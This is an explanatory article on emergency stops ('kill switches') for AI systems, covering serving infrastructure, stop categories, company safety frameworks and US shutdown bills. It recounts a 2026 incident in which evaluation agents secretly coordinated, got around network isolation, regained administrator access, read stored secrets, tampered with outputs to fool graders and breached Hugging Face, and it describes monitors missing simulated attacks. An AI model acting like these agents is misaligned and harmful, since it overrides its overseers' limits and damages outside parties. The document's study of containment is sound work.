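# Emergency-stop policy for advanced AI systems and the infrastructure controls that carry it out

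## What it means to stop an AI system

An emergency stop for an AI system is a rapid action that slows, suspends or shuts down the system to end or prevent serious harm. Journalists and legislators usually call it a "kill switch", after the switch that halts the machines in a factory. In the simplest case, a company that controls the servers running a model can stop it in a similar way, by cutting their power or unplugging their network cable. Michael Vermeer, a RAND Corporation scientist interviewed for *What even is an AI kill switch?*, considers such a local cutoff "probably technically trivial". The comparison is weaker for large commercial systems, which run across many computers at once and so have no single plug, as Axios noted in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. AI agents are harder still to stop because they may have work under way on machines that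 the model's developer does not own.

### How a hosted model and an agent run

A trained model is a file of learned numbers, called weights. The file does nothing on its own. To use it, a company loads a copy into the memory of a host (a physical or virtual computer) and starts a program there, called the model server. The server turns each request into an output, a process called inference. A busy service needs many hosts, and a single copy of a large model can occupy eight graphics processors (GPUs).

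Software called the control plane controls what this fleet runs and stops. Sisodia (2026), in *From Inference Engine to Inference Control Plane*, distinguishes the control plane, which determines where, when and under what policy execution happens, from the engine on each host, which makes execution efficient. A user's request passes through a gateway to a router, which picks a copy of the model, and the server on that host produces the answer. An autoscaler starts and shuts down copies as traffic rises and falls.

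*ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system from the Chinese company Ant Group for sharing GPUs between models. The paper divides a running copy of a model into four layers: the process with its compiled code, the weights in memory, a cache of intermediate results, and the requests in progress. A stop can destroy all four or spare some, which affects how long a restart takes. Shi and colleagues measured 244 to 277 seconds to start the model GLM-5.2 from nothing, but about four seconds to wake a copy whose process was still alive and whose weights had stayed in the host's main memory.

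Control planes also make it less clear what "stopped" means. A copy of a model can exist without receiving any traffic. The controller in *Cross-Model Autoscaling for Shared LLM Serving* (2026) counts a copy as routable only once it is ready and visible to the gateway. Taking a model off the gateway therefore cuts off new requests but leaves the process running. Killing the process may not stop the model for long. In ModelLess, an operator can delete a group of running copies, but the system rebuilds the group as long as the service that needs it exists. Commercial operators want this automatic repair in normal operation, but a stop has to prevent it.

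An agent is a model plus an agent harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and credentials and calls it repeatedly until the task is finished. The model runs on its provider's hosts. The harness may run there too, or on a customer's machines, and the commands it issues may run somewhere else. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that separates the harness from the sandbox (the isolated environment where the model's code runs) and keeps a session log outside both. Under the self-hosted option in Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, the harness stays with Anthropic while the sandbox moves to infrastructure the customer controls.

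Either the provider or the customer can halt such an agent, with different results. If the provider refuses the harness's requests, the model can choose no further actions, but a command already running in the customer's sandbox continues. If the customer also runs the harness, the customer could connect it to another company's model. If the customer kills the harness or the sandbox, that task stops, but the model continues to serve everyone else. This stop may be temporary because Anthropic designed the harness and sandbox to be disposable. When a harness crashes, a new one reads the session log and resumes from the last event. When a sandbox dies, the model receives an error and may request a new one.

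### Policy, order and capability

Public debate about kill switches tends to conflate stop policies, stop orders and stop capabilities. A stop policy is a set of written rules on when to stop a system, who decides, what to stop and how to restart. A stop order is an instruction from a company official or a government to carry out a particular stop. A stop capability is the working technical means of obeying that order. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, treats orders and capabilities separately. One subsection would require large AI companies to maintain the means of stopping, and another would empower the Secretary of Homeland Security to order their use.

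A company may have an excellent off switch but no rule about who may use it, and a regulator may send a lawful shutdown order to a firm that cannot find every running copy of the system. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer in a kill switch system". *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) argues that current US proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would do it. The paper focuses on shutting off electrical power, but its criticism applies to other ways of stopping a system too.

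### Degrees of stopping

A stop order can require quite different actions. Most of the actions below appear in the "graduated" framework of the AI Kill Switch Act. The framework also includes disabling a single capability of a model, but it does not include deletion.

| Action | Effect | What survives | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttling | Cuts the rate of inference, user access or computing power | The whole service, slower or smaller | Lift the limit |
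| Suspending | Halts the system for a time | Weights, and often the process and saved work | Resume, within seconds if the weights stayed in memory |
| Rolling back | Moves work to an earlier version | A working service on older weights | Redeploy the newer version |
| Shutting down | Ends the processes and all access | Weights in storage | Full restart |
| Deleting weights | Erases the model file | Only copies outside the owner's reach | Train again |

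Throttling gains time but leaves the harmful behaviour unchanged. Rolling back suits a fault introduced by the latest release, and it keeps the service running for hospitals or utilities that depend on it. It works only if the operator has kept the older version ready to run and that version lacks the same fault. Anyone who holds the stored weights and enough hardware can undo a shutdown. Deletion is the only irreversible action in the table, but it is a poor emergency measure because it destroys evidence that investigators would want and does nothing about a copy that has already leaked. The House bill would require a company that received a stop order to preserve the weights.

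These actions differ from a pause on AI development, although the two are often discussed together. An emergency stop halts an existing system and leaves its developer free to train the next one, while a pause restricts the training of future models and could leave every deployed model running. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Meta and other companies signed a statement asking the federal government to help build tools to "deliberately pace" AI development. The office of Ted Lieu, the congressman who introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, has cited that statement in arguing for a kill switch, although the signatories were not asking for one.

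### Safe states and the three stop categories

Engineers have worked on stopping industrial machinery for much longer. Their central idea is the safe state, a condition in which the machine endangers nobody. A machine without power is often in its safe state, but not always. For example, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006), a since-replaced edition of the international standard on emergency stops, forbids a stop that would disable equipment for freeing trapped people.

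A separate standard on the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, whose sixth edition the IEC (2016) published, distinguishes three categories of stop. In outline, following Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* and Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1...*, they are:

- Category 0: immediate removal of power from the actuators, the parts that move the machine. This is an uncontrolled stop.
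- Category 1: a controlled stop with the power on, followed by removal of power once the machine is at rest.
- Category 2: a controlled stop after which the power stays on.

Only categories 0 and 1 count as emergency stops under the ISO standard. *Stop Category*, a short guide from the industrial sensor maker wenglor, limits category 2 to changes of operating mode. Just as important as the categories, the ISO standard requires the emergency stop to work at all times and override every other function. No start command may take effect until a person resets the stop by hand, and nobody may use the stop as a substitute for other safeguards.

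The standards concern machines with moving parts, so they apply to AI by analogy. For a model server, the actuator is the process that generates text, and its power is processor time or electricity. For an agent, the actuators are its tools, and credentials are a large part of what powers them.

A category 0 stop of a model server means killing the process or cutting the host's electricity. All four layers disappear from that host at once, users see their answers break off, and a server running GLM-5.2 would take four minutes to come back. The stop itself does modest harm, because the operator can rebuild nearly everything from stored weights. It can do much more harm when an agent is halfway through a task. If the agent is moving a customer database and has deleted half of the old records, an instant kill leaves the database in that state. Programs that the agent started on other machines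 keep running, and its access tokens remain valid. A log kept outside the agent at least shows what it had done. An operator can reconstruct a whole run from the session log, according to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*.

A category 1 stop lets the server finish its current work before it is shut down. Engineers call this draining. In *ePACT* (2026), a paper on managing the energy use of model servers, a copy due for deactivation accepts no new requests and completes the ones it has. Killing the process afterwards would complete the category 1 stop. Draining can take as long as the longest request in progress, and it lets a dangerous request finish along with the harmless ones. For an agent, the equivalent is to complete or reverse the current step, end the programs it launched, save the log, revoke its credentials and only then kill the harness. That seems the right default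 for useful work that has gone wrong. It is a bad plan when the agent itself is the hazard, because the cleanup depends on the harness, and perhaps the model, working as intended. Industrial category 1 stops usually run on a timer, and wenglor describes category 1 as a time-delayed disconnection. An AI operator could likewise set a timer outside the agent that cuts everything off after a fixed number of seconds, whether or not the agent has finished.

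Category 2 corresponds to suspension. In *ePACT*, a drained copy keeps its weights in GPU memory so that it can return without reloading them. A suspended agent keeps its log, its place in the task and, unless somebody revokes them, its credentials. Suspension suits a doubtful alarm that a person needs a little time to examine. In real danger, its defect is that everything needed to start again is still in place. In ModelLess, for example, a sleeping copy stays in the routing table, and the next user request wakes it.

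Manual reset may be the most useful industrial rule to borrow. If an AI operator only kills a process, the autoscaler can replace it and a new harness can continue from the log. To satisfy the rule, the operator has to record the stop as a standing prohibition that those automatic systems obey until a named person lifts it.

### Levels, owners and the runtime floor

In a factory, the person who presses an emergency-stop button normally works for the firm that owns the machine. With AI, the hosts, the network, the harness and the model may have four different owners. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues (2026), who work at or with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, divide the problem into intervention levels, owners and actions. Intervention levels are the places where a stop can act, from hardware and physical infrastructure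 up to software and communications. Each level has one or more intervention owners, the parties with technical control of the switch, who need not be the model's developer. Each level also allows intervention actions that range from narrow to broad. At the network level, an owner can block one address or sever connections among many, and at the infrastructure level, an owner can disconnect one chip or an entire data centre.

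Software controls cover the same range as hardware controls. MuleSoft, which is part of Salesforce, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch. Axios reported that it lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account.

The choice of action depends on the incident. For a criminal misusing a commercial model, Feldgoise and colleagues suggest filtering addresses, restricting access to the model, blocking the harness or disconnecting chips. An agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader measures at once, and coordination among their owners. Whoever issues the order has to know where the incident originates, the least disruptive action that would end it, who owns that action and how to reach them, and how to verify the result. The scheme lays out options but provides no evidence on how fast or reliable they are, and the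 CSET team acknowledges that its levels do not neatly match the layers of real AI systems.

The host sits between the physical infrastructure and the AI software, and an owner can control the system there fairly precisely and fairly independently of the model. A host-level control is a limit or stop that the host's operating system, hypervisor or management hardware enforces from outside the AI application. A hypervisor divides one physical computer into several virtual ones, and management hardware is separate circuitry that lets an administrator control the machine remotely. The runtime floor is the minimum set of these controls that the host enforces whatever the model or application does. It might consist of a cap on processor time, a short list of permitted network connections and a way to kill every process the agent has started on that host.

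In CSET's terms, whoever administers the host owns the runtime floor, and the available actions range from ending one process to halting the whole machine. An agent split between two companies therefore has two floors. The provider's floor can end inference on the provider's hosts, and the customer's floor can end the harness or sandbox on the customer's hosts, but neither can act on the other company's hosts. The host can observe processes, memory and connections but cannot distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones, so apart from enforcing fixed limits, a floor can only carry out decisions that people or monitoring systems make elsewhere. A floor is also no stronger than the host's security, since a program that gains administrator rights can remove limits that the operating system imposes.

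### Why the question became urgent in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal cybersecurity evaluations got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a major repository of AI models and code, as OpenAI recounted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23 in light of OpenAI's admission, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), an article on Lieu's office website. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing, Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Public opinion had become receptive, with six in ten US adults in a September poll seeing at least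 a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, according to Klaassen and Frazier's *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026). Also in September, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark raised the idea of mandatory kill switches for AI systems, by Hall's account.

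## How developers detect trouble and decide to stop

An emergency stop inside an AI company has four stages. A signal suggests that something is wrong. Someone triages it, judging whether it is real and how serious it is. A person with authority decides what to do, and engineers or software carry out the decision. A failure at any stage delays the stop. For example, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert before the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. Staff investigated but let the evaluation responsible for the breach continue, and the company halted it 22 days after the alert.

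OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) lists automated monitoring, employees, user feedback, regulators and the press as sources of warning signs. Automated monitoring increasingly means that one AI model reads another's reasoning and actions, and such monitors miss a lot. Axios described a test in which Anthropic ran its monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitor missed 20 of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time. If each run had an independent 50% chance of catching an attack, about one attack in a thousand would have escaped all ten. The misses evidently have a common cause, so running the same monitor again helps little. Anthropic designed these attacks for the test, and ordinary misbehaviour may be easier to spot. But METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several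 previously unknown vulnerabilities.

### What the companies have promised

In May 2024, to coincide with a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among them. Each company was to publish a safety framework explaining when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" and how it would stay below that threshold. According to the UK government, in the most extreme circumstances the companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below the threshold.

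The companies set these thresholds themselves, with input from governments where appropriate. The promise concerns the decision to build or release a model, so a company could keep it and still have no plan to withdraw a model within hours once millions of people are using it.

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tests its models for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the highest threshold, called Critical, the company promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI Leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the result. The framework therefore identifies a collective decision-maker, but it sets no deadline or technical method for the halt, which applies to models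 in development.

The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, comes closer to addressing emergencies. It refers to an internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan and response teams that investigate incidents and contain them if necessary. In its section on incidents, OpenAI does not say who can order a suspension, how quickly, or by what means. The framework covers models that OpenAI has released and, only in some cases, models it uses internally.

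Anthropic once had the firmest commitment to pause. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, it committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, from February 2026, moved away from this commitment. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by an advocate of the change, concedes that Anthropic had given the impression of binding itself to pause unilaterally. The post adds that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones.

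In version 3.1, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it considers that appropriate. Any company already has that freedom, so the clause creates no obligation. In its notes on versions 3.0 to 3.3, Anthropic gives no deadline or technical means for a pause and does not identify the person or office that would order one. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, the power to request outside review of the company's risk reports, but such a review is probably too slow to help in an emergency.

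Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, follows Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Before a release, "the appropriate governance function", which Google does not identify, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. After a release, Google may revise its safety case (a written argument that the risk is acceptable) in response to incidents, and the same body reviews any important revision. If the body found the risk unacceptable, Google would presumably withdraw the model, but the framework has no procedure for doing so. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter critique, calls the governance section thin and objects to the reliance on internal judgment.

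| Document | Who decides on a halt | Time limit | Technical means |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | None given for the halt | None given for the halt |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Unnamed response teams contain incidents | None in the incident section | None in the incident section |
| Anthropic, notes on Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 to 3.3 | The company, at its discretion | None | None |
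| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | An unnamed "governance function" judges risk | None | None |

The companies may well have faster and more detailed private procedures. OpenAI's incident plan is one example, and Google lists round-the-clock incident response as a possible security measure. But outsiders cannot tell from the published frameworks whether any of the three could suspend a deployed model within an hour or would need a week. The best public evidence of how a stop works in practice comes from the Hugging Face breach.

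### The Hugging Face breach

On August 26, 2026, OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports on the breach. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarises them. Most of what follows comes from OpenAI's own report. The agents responsible were working on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran the evaluation in an isolated environment with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability.

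The first warnings came in May, when agents in separate runs began leaving notes for one another in a shared internal service, although OpenAI had given them no means of communicating. Around May 26, an internal team saw some of this activity, along with instances of forbidden internet access. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the agents' message board or its significance.

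On June 27, a cybersecurity tool raised an alert about suspicious activity inside the research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that its agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. The failure was one of judgment, because OpenAI had a signal, had correctly identified its source and had people on duty who could act.

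A second opportunity came on July 5, after heavy activity by the agents had knocked the shared service offline. Responders discovered that somebody had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service down, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the route it knew about. It resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7 without understanding how the agents were cooperating. Just after midnight UTC on July 8, agents reached the public internet by another route.

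The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did. Its AI-assisted system for sorting through security data flagged the intrusion, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and the company announced it on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. The two companies connected the intrusion to OpenAI's agents on July 20. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that OpenAI had found in its own investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

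By then OpenAI had begun to stop the agents for a different reason. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, its monitoring tool raised an alert about activity inside OpenAI's own systems. Responders began ending the active runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring. They also took full control of an underlying host, and a program with that control can defeat a runtime floor.

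| Date | What OpenAI halted | Time since the July 19 alert |
|---|---|---|
| July 19, 17:37 UTC | Began ending active ExploitGym runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| July 20 | Blocked all new ExploitGym runs and cut the research environment's outbound network access | Within 36 hours |
| July 23 | Reported all work involving the model family shut down, and locked the weights | About 4 days |
| July 25 | Stopped all training and inference for the main model and its derivatives | About 6 days |
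| July 29 | Found and shut down one more checkpoint of the same family | About 10 days |

On July 29, OpenAI found a checkpoint, a saved version of a model from some point in its training, that had little traffic. The shutdown reported on July 23 was therefore incomplete, even though OpenAI owned the models and was searching for copies in its own research systems.

OpenAI's response probably limited the damage to its own infrastructure, but it came too late to help Hugging Face, where the known intrusion had ended six days earlier. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered a response sooner.

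OpenAI managed a smaller stop more easily that summer. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that showed new kinds of failure while a limited group of employees was using it. OpenAI paused access, built evaluations from the failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. The model was known and had few users, so OpenAI had no hidden copies to look for and few people to inconvenience.

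### OpenAI's rebuilt response

After the breach, OpenAI expanded its monitoring of chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. The monitors look for signs of deception, sabotage, data theft, and attempts to get around safeguards. They now cover reinforcement learning, internal coding agents, and evaluations of OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company wants to extend them to every workload in which a model has tools.

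OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect something concerning. The most severe alerts page responders at any hour, and those responders may end the experiment. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This new rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a run to continue, whereas the June run continued because nobody made a sufficient case for stopping it.

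If the same rule had applied to the July 19 alert, responders would have had to pause the runs by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. They would also have needed a way to find the right runs quickly. OpenAI is still developing tools to halt evaluations across the company by workload, type of agent or type of task.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the models were often explicit in their reasoning about what they were doing. But OpenAI made this assessment after the event, when it knew what to look for, which weakens it as evidence. A page in July would also have helped only if the responders had made a better decision than their colleagues did in June.

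OpenAI is working on infrastructure that would end an evaluation automatically if no responder answered a page within a short time. According to Axios, its stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". The company is still defining the severity levels that would trigger escalation and clarifying who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart. These measures mainly concern research and internal use, so they do not fill the gap in the published frameworks on suspending a commercial model.

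OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had preliminary evidence in August that Astra, an unreleased model, might meet the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused parts of its AI development for two weeks, its first such pause over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack, but the pause shows that a written threshold can lead a company to act even to its own disadvantage. However, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether two weeks was enough. Anthropic, which was likewise judging its own models, said in August that its most capable ones would not require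 a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

### Accidents and adversaries

A year before the breach, RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies had no consistent approach to escalation and no clear threshold at which a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. RAND defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Detection depended heavily on the developers' own tests and monitoring, and models may behave differently when they are being tested.

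The report proposes that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. Developers should write clear escalation protocols, rehearse them regularly and prepare containment measures that are fast and flexible. Governments should consider mandatory incident reporting and protect employees who raise concerns. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone notices.

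These preparations are sensible, but they leave others to define the threshold. On June 27, OpenAI's responders had protocols of some kind and had correctly traced an alert. But they apparently had no rule requiring them to stop the run if they found unauthorised communication between agents combined with suspicious network activity.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes different responses for accidents and for adversaries. In an accidental loss of control, no system is trying to defeat its overseers. For instance, several agents might interact too quickly for people to follow, or compete for a resource until they exhaust it. Breaking the connection between the agents ends the problem. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for these cases, automatic stops that operators install in advance and can reset quickly. Stock exchanges similarly halt trading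 when prices fall steeply, and nuclear reactors shut down when a safety measurement leaves its permitted range. If the breaker fails or an attacker compromises it, the system should disconnect.

In an adversarial loss of control, an AI system deliberately works against its overseers and adapts to what they do. Gruetzemacher recommends a series of increasingly severe measures, each authorised by more senior officials than the last. Responders keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. Lifting it early could let the threat return, because a contained system might have hidden dormant copies of itself or might resume when its hosts restart.

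The framework also sorts incidents into three classes by the severity of the response:

- Class 0 needs no significant restriction of critical infrastructure. A response may go as far as shutting one data centre.
- Class 1 involves shutting down computing clusters or parts of the network.
- Class 2 involves a widespread emergency shutdown of infrastructure such as electrical power, which could harm billions of people.

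Gruetzemacher considers automatic breakers generally unsuitable for Class 2 because a false alarm would be catastrophic. A stop on that scale would need extremely strong evidence and approval at the highest political level.

Distinguishing accidents from adversaries helps with planning, but responders may be unable to tell which they face when an alert arrives. The Hugging Face agents were trying to get answers to test questions and had no evident aim of escaping human control. Yet they coordinated, got around network restrictions and regained administrator access after OpenAI had revoked it. OpenAI also found that the models sometimes tampered with their outputs to fool automated graders, though it saw little evidence that they tried to thwart human reviewers. A responder watching this on July 19 could reasonably have called it either an accident or an attack. Gruetzemacher acknowledges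 that complex cases can overlap, and leaves detection and verification outside the framework.

Responders know at the outset how much a stop would interrupt and how easily they could undo it. That may be a better basis for deciding what to automate, though it depends heavily on the number of false alarms.

### False alarms and the size of a stop

Suppose a developer hosts 10 million agent runs a day and one run in 100 million is a true emergency. The developer's monitor catches 90% of emergencies and raises a false alarm on one harmless run in 100,000. These figures are illustrative, and a 90% detection rate is optimistic compared with Anthropic's test results.

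True emergencies occur 0.1 times a day, or once every ten days. The monitor catches 0.09 of them a day on average. It also raises about 100 false alarms a day, which is 10 million divided by 100,000. The chance that any particular alarm is real is therefore:

0.09 / (0.09 + 100) ≈ 0.0009, or 0.09%

The monitor wrongly flags very few harmless runs, but emergencies are so rare that only about one alarm in 1,100 is genuine.

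Whether to stop automatically depends on the cost of a mistaken stop. If there are 1,100 false alarms for every real one, an automatic stop is worthwhile when the harm it averts in a real emergency is more than about 1,100 times the cost of a mistaken stop. If interrupting a run costs $10, the harm averted must exceed about $11,000, which a serious intrusion could easily do. If stopping a whole fleet costs $10 million, the harm averted must exceed about $11 billion.

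The case for stopping single runs automatically is strong. The developer would wrongly interrupt 100 of 10 million runs a day, and if it suspended them and kept their saved work, most users would lose only some time. The main exceptions are tasks that are dangerous to leave half finished, such as the database migration described earlier. These tasks need a controlled stop.

Having a person review each alarm before stopping a run would delay the stop without being much better at separating real alarms from false ones. If each review took 30 minutes, 100 alarms a day would occupy two people around the clock. They would dismiss about 1,100 false alarms for each real one, and may come to expect every alarm to be false. It makes more sense to suspend the run first and then have a person decide whether to resume it.

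Applying the same automatic rule to the whole fleet would shut everything down about once every 14 minutes. If each restart took about four minutes, as Shi and colleagues measured for GLM-5.2, the service would be unavailable for about seven hours a day. To limit mistaken fleet-wide stops to one a year, the monitor could raise only one false alarm in 3.65 billion runs, a rate 36,500 times lower than the one assumed here. A developer could move closer to that rate by making the monitor less sensitive, but it would then miss more real emergencies.

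Stopping single runs would not have been enough at OpenAI. The agents passed credentials and methods to one another, so other runs could have continued the work of any that OpenAI killed. The developer therefore needs a way to stop a group of runs, such as all those in one evaluation or all those belonging to one customer, without stopping the whole fleet.

Several alarms in one such group are much stronger evidence of trouble than a single alarm. Suppose that the 10 million runs form 10,000 groups of 1,000. If false alarms occur at random, two will fall in the same group on the same day about once every two days somewhere in the fleet, and three will do so about once every 600 days. The developer could reasonably pause a whole group automatically after three alarms in one day. False alarms are not fully random in practice, because a faulty software update might set off dozens at once, but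 a mistaken pause would usually delay only one customer or one experiment.

One emergency per 100 million runs is an average, and some types of work are far more dangerous than others. If one run in 10,000 were an emergency in a cybersecurity evaluation with its safeguards off, about 90% of the same monitor's alarms would be real. OpenAI's evaluation carried a further risk because no model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on their message board. An alarm from such an evaluation warrants an immediate stop, even if the same alarm from an office assistant could wait for review.

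The decision to stop a whole fleet is better made by a person, because stopping it is so disruptive and a person can look for independent evidence first. But people can take too long, as OpenAI did on July 19, when it took five and a half hours. Whoever decides needs a deadline and a default action if they miss it, much as OpenAI now has for individual experiments. In the meantime, automatic pauses on the suspect groups can limit the damage. Gruetzemacher allows one exception, an automatic breaker with an extreme threshold, for an emergency in which people can no longer carry out containment themselves.

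## The shutdown bills in the US Congress

In the cases described so far, the developer alone decided whether to stop its system. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to stop their systems and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce order a stop, but would not expressly require companies to be able to carry one out. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch but let companies decide whether to use it. None of the three had become law by the end of November 2026.

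### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Moran's bill, H.R. 9917, would add a section to the Homeland Security Act of 2002. The Secretary of Homeland Security would act through the director of the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

The US House text has two main tests of coverage. An AI system is "covered technology" if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at prevailing US cloud prices. A company is a "covered entity" if it operates such technology, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar mechanism, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

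The first test depends on the price of computing. Suppose that a GPU rents for $3 an hour and performs 400 trillion operations a second in training. Then $100 million buys:

($100,000,000 / $3) × 3,600 × (4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations

That is about half the 10²⁶ operations at which the FRONTIER Act would apply. If the rental price fell to $1.50, the two thresholds would be almost equal. The Secretary would have to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

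The revenue test probably excludes more companies. A well-funded laboratory with no commercial product would have no duties under the bill, however capable its model. It is less clear whether the bill covers a model that a large company has trained but not released. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes covered systems as those offered to third parties. In the bill's text, however, that requirement is part of the definition of the company, and the technology is defined only by the cost of computing. A company that sells one large model could therefore have duties for another that it uses only internally. OpenAI had not released the model involved in the Hugging Face breach, although the bill's exemption for structured testing might have excluded that incident anyway.

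A covered company would have to maintain the technical capability to:

- stop inference
- terminate user access
- suspend access for an account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary identifies as a risk
- shut the system down.

The third capability, suspending a pattern of use, would probably get the most use because it lets a company stop only the activity causing the problem. It is also demanding, because the company must recognise the same behaviour across many accounts. The text does not set a time limit for any of the four capabilities or require companies to test them, so a company that needed a week to stop inference could argue that it complied. CISA might close this gap in its rules, which are due within 90 days of enactment. It would also have to publish voluntary shutdown standards, but these are not due until 180 days after enactment, so companies might have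 to build the capability before they saw the guidance.

Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that companies would also need the capacity to throttle their systems. In the bill's text, throttling appears only in the graduated framework, which the Secretary must consider but need not adopt. The framework would apply when there is evidence of a credible risk of an incident. Its measures include moving a dependent operation to a backup system, and the Secretary would have to consider whether a measure might disrupt critical infrastructure.

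#### What would trigger an order

The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Outside structured testing, four kinds of event would count:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
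- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second kind requires any harm. The bill's examples of loss of control are serious, such as a system that subverts its monitoring or gains unauthorised access to its own weights, but the general definition is much wider. A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the fault has arguably pursued an unintended goal. Companies would have to report every covered incident within 15 days of learning of it, and a large provider might have a great many to report under this reading. The bill directs the Secretary to update the definitions of covered companies and technology, but not the definition of covered incidents.

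The breadth does less harm with orders, because an order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. It also means the Secretary could act on concealment and interference with a shutdown, which are warning signs, before anyone was hurt. But some kind of incident must already have happened. If evaluators found that a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, but nobody had yet used it that way, the Secretary would have no grounds for an order.

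The bill's fifteen-day deadline is also long for a report that may justify an emergency order. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected the intrusion to OpenAI's agents on July 20. If the bill had been in force and covered the breach, OpenAI could have waited until August 4 to report it. In fact, it disclosed the breach publicly within days.

#### What would follow an order

An order could include any of the four actions that companies must be able to perform, none of which halts training. Because the text says an order "may include" these actions, the Secretary could argue for other measures, but a company could reply that Congress meant to cover only the operation of models.

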